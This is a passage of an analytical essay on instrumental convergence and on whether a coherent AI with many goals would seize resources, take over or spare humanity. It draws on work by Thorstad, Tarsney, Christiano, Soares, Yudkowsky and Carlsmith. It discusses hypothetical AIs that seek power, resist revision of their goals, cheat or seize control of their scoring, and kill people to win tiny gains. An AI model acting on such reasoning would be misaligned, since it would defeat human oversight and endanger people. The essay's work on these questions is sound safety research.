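Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values being shut down above all else will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else. We could still use the theorem to predict what an agent will do if we knew nothing about its values, or if training were about equally likely to produce any of the rearrangements. But developers try to choose good reward functions, as Turner and colleagues point out, so we are not completely ignorant of an agent's values.

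Thorstad also questions how the theorem counts options. Suppose the engineers in our example replace the shutdown state, A, with nine states in which the machine harmlessly counts sheep. It can move freely among these states but can never leave them. The machine could now end up in twelve places, nine of them in what Thorstad calls Dreamland. By the same reasoning as before, three quarters of random reward functions favour going there.

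If we accept this, we can easily make AI safer by giving every AI a Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are practically the same, we can't predict much by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown also depends on counting them.

The second reply seems right to me only for agents whose goals ignore the differences between the nine states.

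The paperclip maximizer is one of them. It has no interest in sheep, so all nine states are equally worthless to it, and adding more wouldn't change that. An agent with random rewards would rank the nine states differently, and its favourite state might well be among them. The counting argument therefore works best for agents with very complicated goals. We don't need it for the paperclip maximizer, because we can see directly that a machine in Dreamland makes no paperclips.

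### Random desires

Gallow also asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random, but he looks at its choices in general rather than at a grid of states. He finds that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and choose acts that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

A simple example shows the first bias. Suppose an agent can choose outcome W for certain, outcome X for certain, or a coin toss between Y and Z, and that the utilities of all four outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve. The toss's expected utility is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. The toss is the best option only about 30% of the time, while W and X are each best about 35% of the time. It would be hard to predict a catastrophe from such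 a small bias.

The second bias is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow himself describes an agent that has no reason to preserve its goal, because it can't pursue that goal without changing it. The agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing that button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one changes its goal back.

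Another of his examples is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would keep you waiting. This agent is as single-minded as the paperclip maximizer, but its goal is small and urgent.

One could object that Gallow finds no bias towards gathering resources because his abstract decisions contain little like it. Money and energy are useful because they let an agent do many different things later, which is close to his third bias, towards choices that leave more choices later. Gallow anticipates this and replies that having more choices can have drawbacks, because choices take time to consider and having more of them than others can cause resentment.

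In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence claim. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose it, because the extra lotteries can't hurt the agent and one of them may be better than anything it had. If an option extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever it wants, the agent will almost certainly choose that option, and would even accept some risk to get it.

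Survival fits this account because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is the only option a dead agent has. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Real options rarely compare so neatly, because each usually rules out something that another allows. Tarsney tries a looser definition, in which one option is more powerful than another if it offers more after we relabel the outcomes. Suppose that going up gives a 1/2 chance of X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, both with a 1/6 chance of Z. The first gives a 1/3 chance of X and a 1/2 chance of Y, and the second gives a 1/6 chance of X and a 2/3 chance of Y. If we swap the labels X and Y, the lottery for going up becomes the first of these, so going down offers strictly more. But an agent that prefers X to Y will go up, and one that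 prefers Y to X will go down. With random utilities, these two preferences are equally likely, so the extra power doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

Tarsney concludes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals. He thinks the idea that agents will seek power predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent with a 99% chance of being able to bring about whatever it liked could expect at least 99% of the highest possible utility, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0. Only an agent that already expected about that much would have reason to turn down that chance.

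### How much is enough?

Some agents would turn down more resources. How much an agent wants them depends on the shape of its utility function, meaning how quickly utility rises as resources increase.

The shape of the utility function can also matter more than the number of goals in how an agent divides its resources. With U = p + 2g, an agent that wants both paperclips (p) and gardens (g) spends all 100 units on gardens, as if they were its only goal. With U = √p + 2√g, it spends 20 on paperclips and 80 on gardens.

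Now suppose that an agent has a secure 50 units and can stake them on a gamble for 100 units or nothing. Its utility with nothing is 0, so it should accept if the chance of winning is higher than

U(50) / U(100)

If utility is linear in resources, this is 50/100, or 50%. If utility is the square root of resources, it is √50/√100, or about 71%. If utility is 1 − exp(−R/10), where R is the amount of resources, it is about 99.3%. Linear and square-root utility have no upper limit, but this last function is *bounded*. It approaches 1 without reaching it, and is already about 0.993 at 50 units.

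The square root is *concave*, meaning it has diminishing returns, but it still grows without limit. If the prize were a million units instead of 100, an agent with square-root utility would stake its 50 units on a 0.7% chance of winning, while the agent with the bounded function would still require a 99.3% chance.

How much the agent already has makes a great difference too. The table shows the chance of winning 100 units at which it would stake everything it has:

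| Secure holding | Linear | Square root | 1 − exp(−R/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10 units | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| 50 units | 50% | 71% | 99.3% |

A satiable agent is therefore cautious only if it has enough to lose. If it had only 1 unit, it would take a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of winning.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about paperclips can have the utility function 1 − exp(−p/10), where p is now the amount it spends on paperclips. It would refuse a 99% chance of doubling its 50 units, while the two-goal agent with U = p + 2g would accept any chance of doubling above 50%.

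Having more goals can even make an agent want more resources. Suppose an agent gets 1 − exp(−x/10) from each goal, where x is the amount it spends on that goal, so it does best by dividing its resources equally. If it has 50 units and can stake them all on a bet that would double them, it needs a 99.3% chance of winning with one goal, 92% with two, 62% with ten, and 51% with a hundred. Fifty units nearly satisfy one goal, but satisfying a hundred goals to the same degree would take 5,000 units, so an agent with quickly diminishing returns on each goal may still want a huge amount of resources if it has enough goals.

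### Exactly one million paperclips

A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. If its utility is 1 − exp(−R/10), where R is its resources, more resources always increase utility, so the agent will take them if doing so requires no sacrifice and carries no risk. One might try to prevent this by giving the agent a goal it can complete.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it has no reason to make another, but it can't be certain that the total is right. It might have miscounted, some of the paperclips might not meet the specifications, or its memory might be faulty. Because more checking can always make it slightly more certain, it keeps counting and inspecting the paperclips, and builds more and more computers to look for mistakes it may have missed.

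Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and after its first count it is 99.9999% sure that there are exactly a million. A vast new inspection system would make it 99.99999% sure, raising its expected utility by 0.0000009. The gain is tiny, but the AI has no other use for the materials, so it builds the system.

This requires an AI that cares only about whether the total is right and gives no weight to effort, cost or side effects. The AI must always be able to reduce its doubts by building more, without creating a larger risk than it removes. It must also insist on the best available plan. Bostrom considers an AI that settles for any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, and warns that it might still pick an enormous project, because that would also meet the threshold.

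Here having a single goal does make a difference. If the AI also cared slightly about leaving materials unused, and valued this at more than 0.0000009, it would not build the inspection system. But not every second goal would have this effect. If the AI also wanted as many staples as possible, it would find another use for the materials.

The example also shows much less about violent takeovers than about quiet expansion. Suppose that seizing a factory carried a 1% chance that people would fight back and destroy the paperclips. The AI would risk a loss of about 0.01 to remove a doubt of 0.000001, which is 10,000 times smaller. It would seize the factory only if it was almost certain that the paperclips would survive.

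Bostrom's argument also depends on what it means to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin thinks any argument of this kind must answer that question. If anything that raises the probability of success promotes the goal, then recounting the paperclips for the thousandth time promotes it. But in everyday speech, we would probably say the AI had finished long before then.

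### Tiling

Tiling means filling all available matter with copies of whatever small structure scores highest. The standard example is a universe full of paperclips. A very complicated goal can lead to tiling, just as a simple one can.

Divide space into regions of equal size, and suppose that the agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions:

U = v(region 1) + v(region 2) + v(region 3) + ...

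The function v may have a million terms, covering beauty, friendship, knowledge and anything else the agent cares about. Even so, the arrangement that scores highest on v in one region also scores highest in every other region. Unless several arrangements tie, the agent does best by repeating the same one everywhere.

For example, suppose there are a million regions, and each can hold either a garden worth 10 or a library worth 9. Gardens everywhere are worth 10 million, while an even mixture is worth 9.5 million. The agent will therefore build only gardens, even though it values libraries nearly as much.

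An alien could have all the values of an ordinary person, plus a passion for filling the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. If it values this far more than everything else, its values will lead to a very simple future even though they are complicated.

The result depends on scoring each region separately and adding up the scores. The tiles need not be dull. If v rewards friendship and conversation, a region may have to be the size of a city to score well, and the agent would then build the same city again and again. Describing that city might take a billion bits, and the instruction to repeat it everywhere would add only a few more.

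A simple goal can require very complicated means. To fill the universe with paperclips, a machine would probably need spacecraft, factories, and ways to deal with any civilizations it met. An observer who arrived partway through might not guess how simple the goal was.

An agent can escape tiling if it values variety, so that a second copy of something is worth less than the first. Let a be the number of gardens and b the number of libraries, and suppose that

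U = 10√a + 9√b

With a million regions, the agent now builds about 552,000 gardens and 448,000 libraries, for a utility of about 13,450, compared with 10,000 from gardens alone. The philosopher Will MacAskill has been developing a similar idea in population ethics, according to a summary of his interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. On his "saturation view", diversity is valuable in itself and each additional replica of the same type of life adds less value, so the best future would not consist of copies of the single best life.

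An agent with a single goal can still seek variety. For example, one that wanted as many different paperclip designs as possible would gain nothing from repeating a design.

A love of variety doesn't prevent expansion either. The agent in the example fills every region, and it would be better off with twice as many. If there were always another kind of thing to build, it might never run out of uses for matter, just as the agent with a hundred satiable goals kept wanting more. It would still want to use the whole universe, though the result would be far more interesting than a universe full of paperclips.

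### Making AI easier to satisfy

If how many resources an AI wants depends on the shape of its utility function, developers could try to influence that shape, even if they can't fully control the AI's goals. MacAskill proposes training AIs to be risk averse about resources, as nearly all humans are, and then offering to pay them for cooperating. In the interview Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he limits the proposal to fairly early AIs that might be able to take over but could easily fail if they tried.

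He first considers an AI whose utility is linear in money. If the world economy were worth a quadrillion dollars and the AI had a 50% chance of seizing it, the AI would want at least $500 trillion to leave us alone. If its chance were one in a billion billion, the attempt would be worth a tenth of a cent, so the AI would accept almost any payment.

A risk-averse AI would be cheaper to satisfy. Suppose its utility is 1 − exp(−R/$100,000). A guaranteed million dollars would then give it 99.995% of its maximum possible utility, so it would prefer the money unless it was almost certain that it could take over. MacAskill thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies for a similar reason, since people there have a lot to lose and little to gain. He suggests offering an AI a million dollars if it can show that it is misaligned, or paying it for evidence about other AIs.

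The AI would have to believe that it would get the money. It can't go to court over a broken contract, as a person can. It might also suspect that the offer was a test, since the people making it control almost everything it sees. If it thought there was only a 60% chance of payment, the offer would itself be a gamble, and an AI with the utility function above would prefer a takeover with a 70% chance of success. MacAskill thinks developers can overcome much of this difficulty, but he doesn't claim that it will disappear.

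A related proposal is to satisfy any unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy. For example, training might leave an AI with a desire for high scores on its work. Developers could give it nearly full marks for every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and reserve a small bonus for doing the task well. The AI would then have little reason to cheat or to seize control of the scoring. Similarly, many people would steal food if they were starving, but few do when they have plenty.

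This could make the AI less useful, because an AI that expects nearly the maximum reward regardless of effort might not try as hard. Developers would also have to find out what it wants, and it might not tell them. If it became much more powerful than humans, it might be able to secure its rewards itself more reliably than by depending on anyone's promise.

The AI might also have other goals that are not so cheap. Let s be what it spends on a satiable goal and g what it spends on an insatiable one, and suppose that

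U = 100(1 − exp(−s/10)) + g

With 50 units, the agent spends about 23 on the first goal and 27 on the second. If it had only the first goal, it would not gamble all 50 unless its chance of winning were at least 99.3%, however large the prize. With both goals, it would gamble them to win a million units if the chance of winning were better than about 1 in 8,500.

Small tests would not reveal the difference. With up to about 23 units, the AI does best by spending everything on the satiable goal, so it accepts and refuses the same gambles as an AI with no other goal.

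## Would a coherent agent with many goals leave humans alive?

The paperclip maximizer places no value on human lives, but an agent with a hundred goals might value them a little. Yudkowsky thinks the number of goals makes no difference and expects such an agent to kill everyone too. Whether he is right depends partly on whether the agent values people more than what it would give up by sparing them.

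### Weighing human survival

Suppose that an AI has the utility function

U = A + wH

Here A is how much the AI achieves of its other goals, as a fraction of the most it could achieve. H is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight the AI gives to our survival. For the paperclip maximizer, w is 0 by definition.

Let c be the share of everything else that the AI would have to give up to spare us, and let w be the utility it gets from our survival. Its utility is 1 if it kills us and 1 − c + w if it spares us, so a coherent agent spares us if w is greater than c.

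If w is one millionth and c is one billionth, sparing us gives a utility of 1.000000999, and killing us gives 1. A coherent agent would spare us even for this tiny difference, and would still do so if c were 900 times higher. Coherence helps us here, since a less consistent agent might overlook such a small gain. But if w were only a trillionth, a coherent agent would kill us, even though our survival was one of its goals.

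The figure of about a billionth is based on the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. A superintelligence might build a shell of collectors around the Sun to capture its light, which would leave the Earth dark and frozen. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that if the AI left a hole big enough to keep the Earth lit, it would lose about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. If the AI could also reach other stars, this would be an even smaller share of what it could achieve.

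Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would refuse, although he would hardly notice the loss. Yudkowsky is replying to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big, and he is right to reject that argument. If w is 0, the agent has no reason to spare us, however little it would lose by doing so. But he concludes only that superintelligences that *don't care about us* won't spare us the light, as a commenter noticed on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the essay.

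The comparison works less well for an AI that does care a little. Even a generous Arnault has a good reason to refuse, because giving $77.18 to each of eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion. But the AI would have to leave only one hole for all of us.

Several things could make c much higher than a billionth:

- **The Earth moves.** A rigid shell would need a gap all the way round the Earth's orbit, which would take up about 43 millionths of its area. An AI with a w of one millionth would not pay that much. It would have to use separate collectors that moved out of the way, or light the Earth by other means.
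- **Humans could be a threat.** People who have built one superintelligence might build another. If sparing us added a one-in-a-million chance that a rival would destroy everything the AI valued, that risk alone would raise c to a millionth. The AI could watch us closely enough to prevent this, but killing us might be easier.
- **Delay is expensive.** The universe is expanding, so some galaxies pass permanently out of reach while the AI waits. If every year of delay cost a billionth of what it could achieve (an invented figure), it would wait up to 1,000 years for our sake, but no longer.
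- **The Earth is useful early on.** The cost of sunlight arises only once the AI can enclose the Sun. Before that, the Earth may be nearly all it has, and it may want to burn the biosphere for fuel or build factories whose waste heat would kill us.

Rival AIs could add to the last two costs, because an AI that delayed for our sake might lose far more than the time. The AI might also lower c in ways we would hate, such as scanning our brains, destroying our bodies, and running the scans later on a computer. But if its other goals have diminishing returns, giving up a billionth of its resources might reduce its utility by much less than a billionth.

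### The case for a little kindness

Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that minds don't automatically come to care about other minds. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed, but objected to a further claim he thought Soares was making, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that allowing one would probably be a serious mistake even if it didn't.

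By "kindness" he means caring, even very slightly, about whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth, and he took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, so he is surprised that anyone would be so sure AIs will be a million times less kind.

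Farm animals seem to be an obvious counterexample. Christiano answers that we kill cows because it helps us get other things we want, and not for arbitrarily small benefits. In the calculation above, c is high for cows because people like beef. Another participant replied that we spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a small amount of kindness won't protect us if something else outweighs it. That is true, but the AI would need a use for us, or for our planet, that was worth more to it than w.

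Christiano also argues that messy preferences make kindness more likely, because an AI with many unrelated preferences has more chances for at least one of them to be kind. Evolution or training would hardly select against a slight preference for kindness, because acting on it takes almost no resources.

A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose an AI has N equally weighted preferences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being kind. Let c again be one billionth.

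| Number of preferences | Chance that at least one is kind | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10,000 | One hundredth |
| 10,000,000 | More than 99.99% | One ten-millionth |

In the model, an AI with one goal or a hundred almost certainly kills us, but an AI with ten million preferences almost certainly spares us, because even a single kind preference would have 100 times the weight needed to spare us. If the model is roughly right, the number of goals can matter a great deal, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim, though it has to be far larger than the hundred or so in his example.

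The result depends on each preference having a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. If the chance were only one in a trillion, an AI would need about a trillion preferences before we could expect any to be kind, and each would then have a weight of one trillionth, far less than c. Adding more preferences makes the actual weight on kindness more likely to be close to the average, but the average stays at one trillionth. No number of preferences could give us more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival.

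Christiano's argument therefore depends on kindness being reasonably common among the preferences that training produces. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness was an accident, and lists about ten peculiarities of human history that may have caused it, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano replies that having so many causes makes kindness *more* likely in other minds. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have influences of their own, and the more influences there are, the less likely humans are to be an extreme case. AIs, for instance, learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating users well.

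Christiano thinks that asking whether AIs will be kind is different from picking a human trait, such as liking art, and assuming that other minds will share it. He argues that any creature about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind to it, whether or not the creature was kind itself. This removes one source of bias in choosing the question, but humans are still his only example of a kind species.

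He finds one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smarter. If kindness lowered an AI's score in training, a smart enough AI might learn to do without it. He thinks the argument holds only if kindness does lower the score, and says that enough training of that kind would eventually remove it.

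### Caring in the wrong way

Soares replied that he had never meant to blame monomania, and that complexity would not be a "saving grace". In one of the parables in his post, an engineer doesn't think the AI will be monomaniacal. A colleague asks whether humans, who have many goals but don't value squiggles, would seem monomaniacal to a squiggle maximizer, since we would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilizations without ever deciding that we had enough.

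He agrees that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there is a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy the results. But he doubts that an AI would care in the right way. It might grant everyone's wishes, and only the people most careful about what they asked for would survive. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. We would want it to act on what we would choose if we were wiser and knew more, but that is only one of many things that "satisfying our preferences" could mean.

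He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. He suspects that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it to value friendship, whether or not it wanted to learn. An AI's small preference about humans might likewise lead it to make something it liked better.

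Christiano thought this was an odd way to help anyone. If we tried to help creatures and they clearly hated what we proposed, most of us would try something else. He thought a few utilitarians might "help" people in a way most people would consider as bad as murder, but that ordinary kindness includes some respect for other people's autonomy. Another participant added that someone worried about spoiling an alien's life could just leave it alone.

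Soares then said that he and his interlocutor disagreed partly about what counts as helping "in some other intuitively-reasonable manner". He said it is easy to ruin people by giving them power before wisdom, as with teenagers given the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. He wasn't sure whether he would give his own view a probability above 90%.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops his reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that an AI with part of human values is very different from an AI with all of them at a low weight.

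To see the difference, suppose that we judge a future by multiplying three scores between 0 and 1:

V = happiness × freedom × novelty

An AI that wants happiness and freedom for people but doesn't care at all about novelty will choose a future with scores of 1, 1 and 0 if novelty gets in its way even slightly. V is then 0, so the future has nothing we would want, even though the AI shares two thirds of our values. Another AI cares almost entirely about squiggles but gives V a weight of one millionth. If a small corner of the universe is enough for a V of 1, and setting it aside means giving up less than a millionth of the squiggles, people there will have a small but good future with happiness, freedom and novelty.

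An AI that behaves well 95% of the time might therefore be nothing like a person who is 95% good. In another of their examples, an AI acquires something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. People might be delighted, but the AI might preserve only a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. Conservationists might edit nature in the same way, if they could, by removing parasites that eat their hosts alive.

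The supplement also considers an AI that picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call hope of this kind an illusion, though only as their "top guess". They don't expect an AI to acquire preferences from whatever it reads about, and suspect that this is a human quirk related to peer pressure. If it did acquire this one, its other preferences would probably distort it. They list several ways in which it could go wrong even without that:

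- The AI grants any wish, and soon someone wishes for humanity to be destroyed.
- It gives us a small world and satisfies our desires for cruelty and revenge along with our better ones.
- It governs us forever by the values of the 2020s.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves our minds into a computer, where the first to master the system become permanent dictators.

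These would be terrible futures, but in several of them humans are still alive. An AI would have to get many things right to give us a good future, but to leave us alive it would only have to want something that living people are the best way to provide. Even a tyrant who insists on the values of the 2020s needs people to govern. So the list is better evidence that things would go badly if an AI cared about us only slightly than that everyone would die.

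An AI that cares about humans could still treat them badly. Another commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI with a tiny preference for respecting the weak wouldn't also have a tiny preference for watching its enemies suffer, and thought he might prefer to be killed. Christiano agreed that an AI could care about us in ways that conflict with our wishes, and was only denying that it would be indifferent.

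### Leaving one thing out

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single part of it could make the future worthless. His best-known example is an AI that has almost all of our values but doesn't mind repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. He also imagines minds that feel as though they have made discoveries or helped their friends but have done neither, and a universe full of real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

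A mind has to try new things to learn much, but Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't have to get bored to do so. A typical expected utility maximizer would explore only as long as exploring was likely to help. It would then use the best option it had found repeatedly, which would be another case of tiling.

The conclusion depends on how the parts of human value combine. In the formula above, the scores multiply, so a future without novelty is worth nothing. If we added them instead, the same future would score 2 out of a possible 3. Yudkowsky is plausibly right that a single experience repeated forever would be worth very little. But he accepts that not every omission would be so damaging, and losing our taste for cinnamon would surely do less harm.

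The computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised the same worry about more ordinary systems. He has warned that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. If we care about one of those variables, we may hate the result.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a world with L attributes, all of which a human values. The human gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them, and the robot keeps changing the world to better meet that goal. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase every attribute at once.

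One of their examples is a service that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the sum of the four, but tell the system to increase only the first two, which are easier to measure. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100.

Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system improves revenue and engagement, it might first reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, which is the best possible and would please the designers. But the system can still raise revenue and engagement, so it continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than the starting total.

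Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further to increase one the goal includes.

This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest level may not be very bad and the gains may make up for it. The paper's second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. The first is that the lowest possible level of some omitted attribute is low enough. The second is that, for any level of human utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

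A small example shows why both conditions matter. Let x be material comfort and y clean air, with x + y at most 10, and suppose that human utility is

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

People have diminishing returns from both, and they suffer more and more as either one falls. The best choice is 5 of each, for a utility of about −0.01. A robot that cares only about comfort pushes clean air as low as it can go:

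| Lowest possible y | What the robot chooses | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 10, y = 0 | About −1 |
| −5 | x = 15, y = −5 | About −148 |
| −10 | x = 20, y = −10 | About −22,000 |

If human utility were x + y, the robot would do no harm, because every unit of clean air it took away would add a unit of comfort, and people would value the two equally. The compactness condition rules this case out.

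In the theorem, the harm comes from what the robot's goal leaves out, however many terms the goal has. If people cared about 1,000 things and the goal covered 999, the missing one could still fall to its lowest level. A robot with a single goal would serve people perfectly if that goal were the only thing they cared about.

But the theorem requires the goal to give *no* weight to the attributes it leaves out. Suppose that the robot values clean air as people do, but with only a millionth of the weight, so that its utility function is −e^(−x) − 0.000001e^(−y). However low y can go, the robot now lowers it only to about −1.9. Human utility is then about −6.7, which is much worse than the best outcome but far better than −22,000. With a weight of one thousandth, the robot stops at about 1.5, and human utility is about −0.2. In this example, even a very small weight on clean air prevents most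 of the damage.

The model also treats the attributes as separate except for the resources they share. But many things we value require living people. An AI that wanted only genuine friendships between humans would have to keep some humans alive. To predict our extinction because the AI's goal omits something we value, we also need to know that nothing left in the goal requires living people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could hold constant every attribute its goal omits, so any improvement by that goal would also be an improvement for the human. Or the human could keep revising the goal, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the human can react. In their model, the two together lead to the best possible state. But it is hard to see how to build a robot that leaves unchanged everything nobody thought to mention. The second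 remedy works only if the robot lets people revise its goal, and a capable agent that wanted to protect its goal would try to stop them.

### Would humans pass the same test?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that if slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, human values may lead to one too, because people's values differ.

He begins with extremal Goodhart, which he considers the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. Two ways of valuing outcomes may agree about nearly all the options we normally face, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, including arrangements of matter that nobody has considered. The two may be almost unrelated there, so the outcome that scores highest on one may be no better than a random outcome on the other.

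This argument applies to humans as well as AI. Consider two utilitarians, one who wants as much happiness as possible and one who cares only about reducing suffering. Today they would both give a painkiller to someone with a headache. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it to contain nobody. Even two people who both wanted bliss might disagree about which kind was best, and each might regard the other's universe as nearly worthless. Selfish people would conflict for a more ordinary reason, since each would want things for themselves.

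Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeating the best experience, or with happiness that rests on an illusion. Yudkowsky's examples seem to imply that these people would destroy nearly everything of value if they got their way. If we took this argument far enough, we could each trust only ourselves, and perhaps only our present selves, since our values may change slightly by tomorrow.

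Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips, and he argues that anyone who believes in fragility must explain why it affects AIs but not other people. One possible explanation is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but nobody has shown this. Another is that selfish desires are satiable, so people with enough for themselves would turn to more generous aims. In that case, developers could try to make an AI's desires satiable too.

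The best answer is that AIs are much less like us than we are like each other. Carlsmith agrees in a later essay, but this makes fragility a matter of degree. We would need to know how different an agent's values can be from ours before it stops producing anything we care about, and we can't work that out from the general argument. If humans can differ as much as they do without being paperclip maximizers to one another, there must be some room for error.

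Yudkowsky has since put less weight on the 2009 argument. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that the 2025 book "does not go very hard" on it, because he thinks present methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music. He expects training to get some terms of the utility function roughly right in familiar situations. Once the AI has more options, he expects it to find something quite different that satisfies those terms best. The error would then be in the terms themselves, so adding more terms of the same quality wouldn't correct it.

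### Goals that don't have to be exactly right

In 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith reviewed the book's argument in an essay about how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. He accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that are not exactly right, and pursues them with enormous power, the result will be roughly worthless to us. But he makes an exception for an AI whose goals "put non-trivial weight on something exactly right". In that case, w is greater than c, and the AI values precisely what we would want it to.

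He then argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, rather than trying to build AIs whose long-term goals we would be happy to see them pursue without limit. Such an AI would reject certain actions because of what those actions are. For example, an honest agent of this kind won't tell a lie today even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies next week, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world.

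Carlsmith thinks motives like these can work even if they are not exactly right. Suppose that one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that produced the same behaviour throughout training. The two ideas might differ in strange cases but still agree in every case where a lie would help an AI take over. He compares this to image classifiers, which work differently from human vision and make some mistakes that no person would, yet identify most new photographs of cats correctly. He argues that refusing to take over is more like recognizing a cat than like producing the most cat-like image possible, which would be a much harder test of whether a system shared our idea of a cat.

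He also challenges the book's claim that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can satisfy, so that it will always want more resources. Like Christiano's argument about kindness, this claim relies on the idea that the more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is to have one of any given sort. Both conclusions could be true of the same AI. It could always want more resources and also have a slight wish to spare us, and whether it spared us would depend on w and c.

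Like Thorstad, Carlsmith points out that an AI may want more power and still not try to seize it. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that an AI would lose almost nothing by taking over. That may be true of a superintelligence, but Carlsmith is mainly interested in earlier systems. These would face real risks, and he hopes they could help make later systems safe.

He describes several problems with his proposal. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. If its reluctance to lie is too weak, a large enough prize will overcome it, and if it is too strong, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. The AI may also come to understand the world so differently that its old idea of lying no longer applies, as AIXI-atomic's idea of carbon did not apply to real atoms. He calls relying on AIs with strange motives "extremely dangerous" and hopes that earlier AIs will help us find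 an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Both views are compatible with coherence, since an agent that refuses to lie can be coherent at each moment, and so can one that kills everyone for a trillionth of a gain. No one here claims that an AI will spare us just because it has many goals. The disputed premise is that training is very unlikely to produce even a slight preference that a superintelligence could best satisfy by keeping existing people alive. If that is true, w is effectively 0 for an AI with a million goals, as it is for the paperclip maximizer. If it is false, a messy AI might well spare us, provided that c is low enough even during the early period, when it is highest.

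Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise mainly by describing ways that caring could go wrong, without showing how likely each one is. Christiano's evidence against it is a single example of a kind species, and he admits that he has "no idea" under what conditions other forms of life would be kind. Together, these arguments don't justify 90% confidence that everyone would die, and they fall well short of showing that we would be safe.

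## Does becoming more coherent make an agent's goals simpler?

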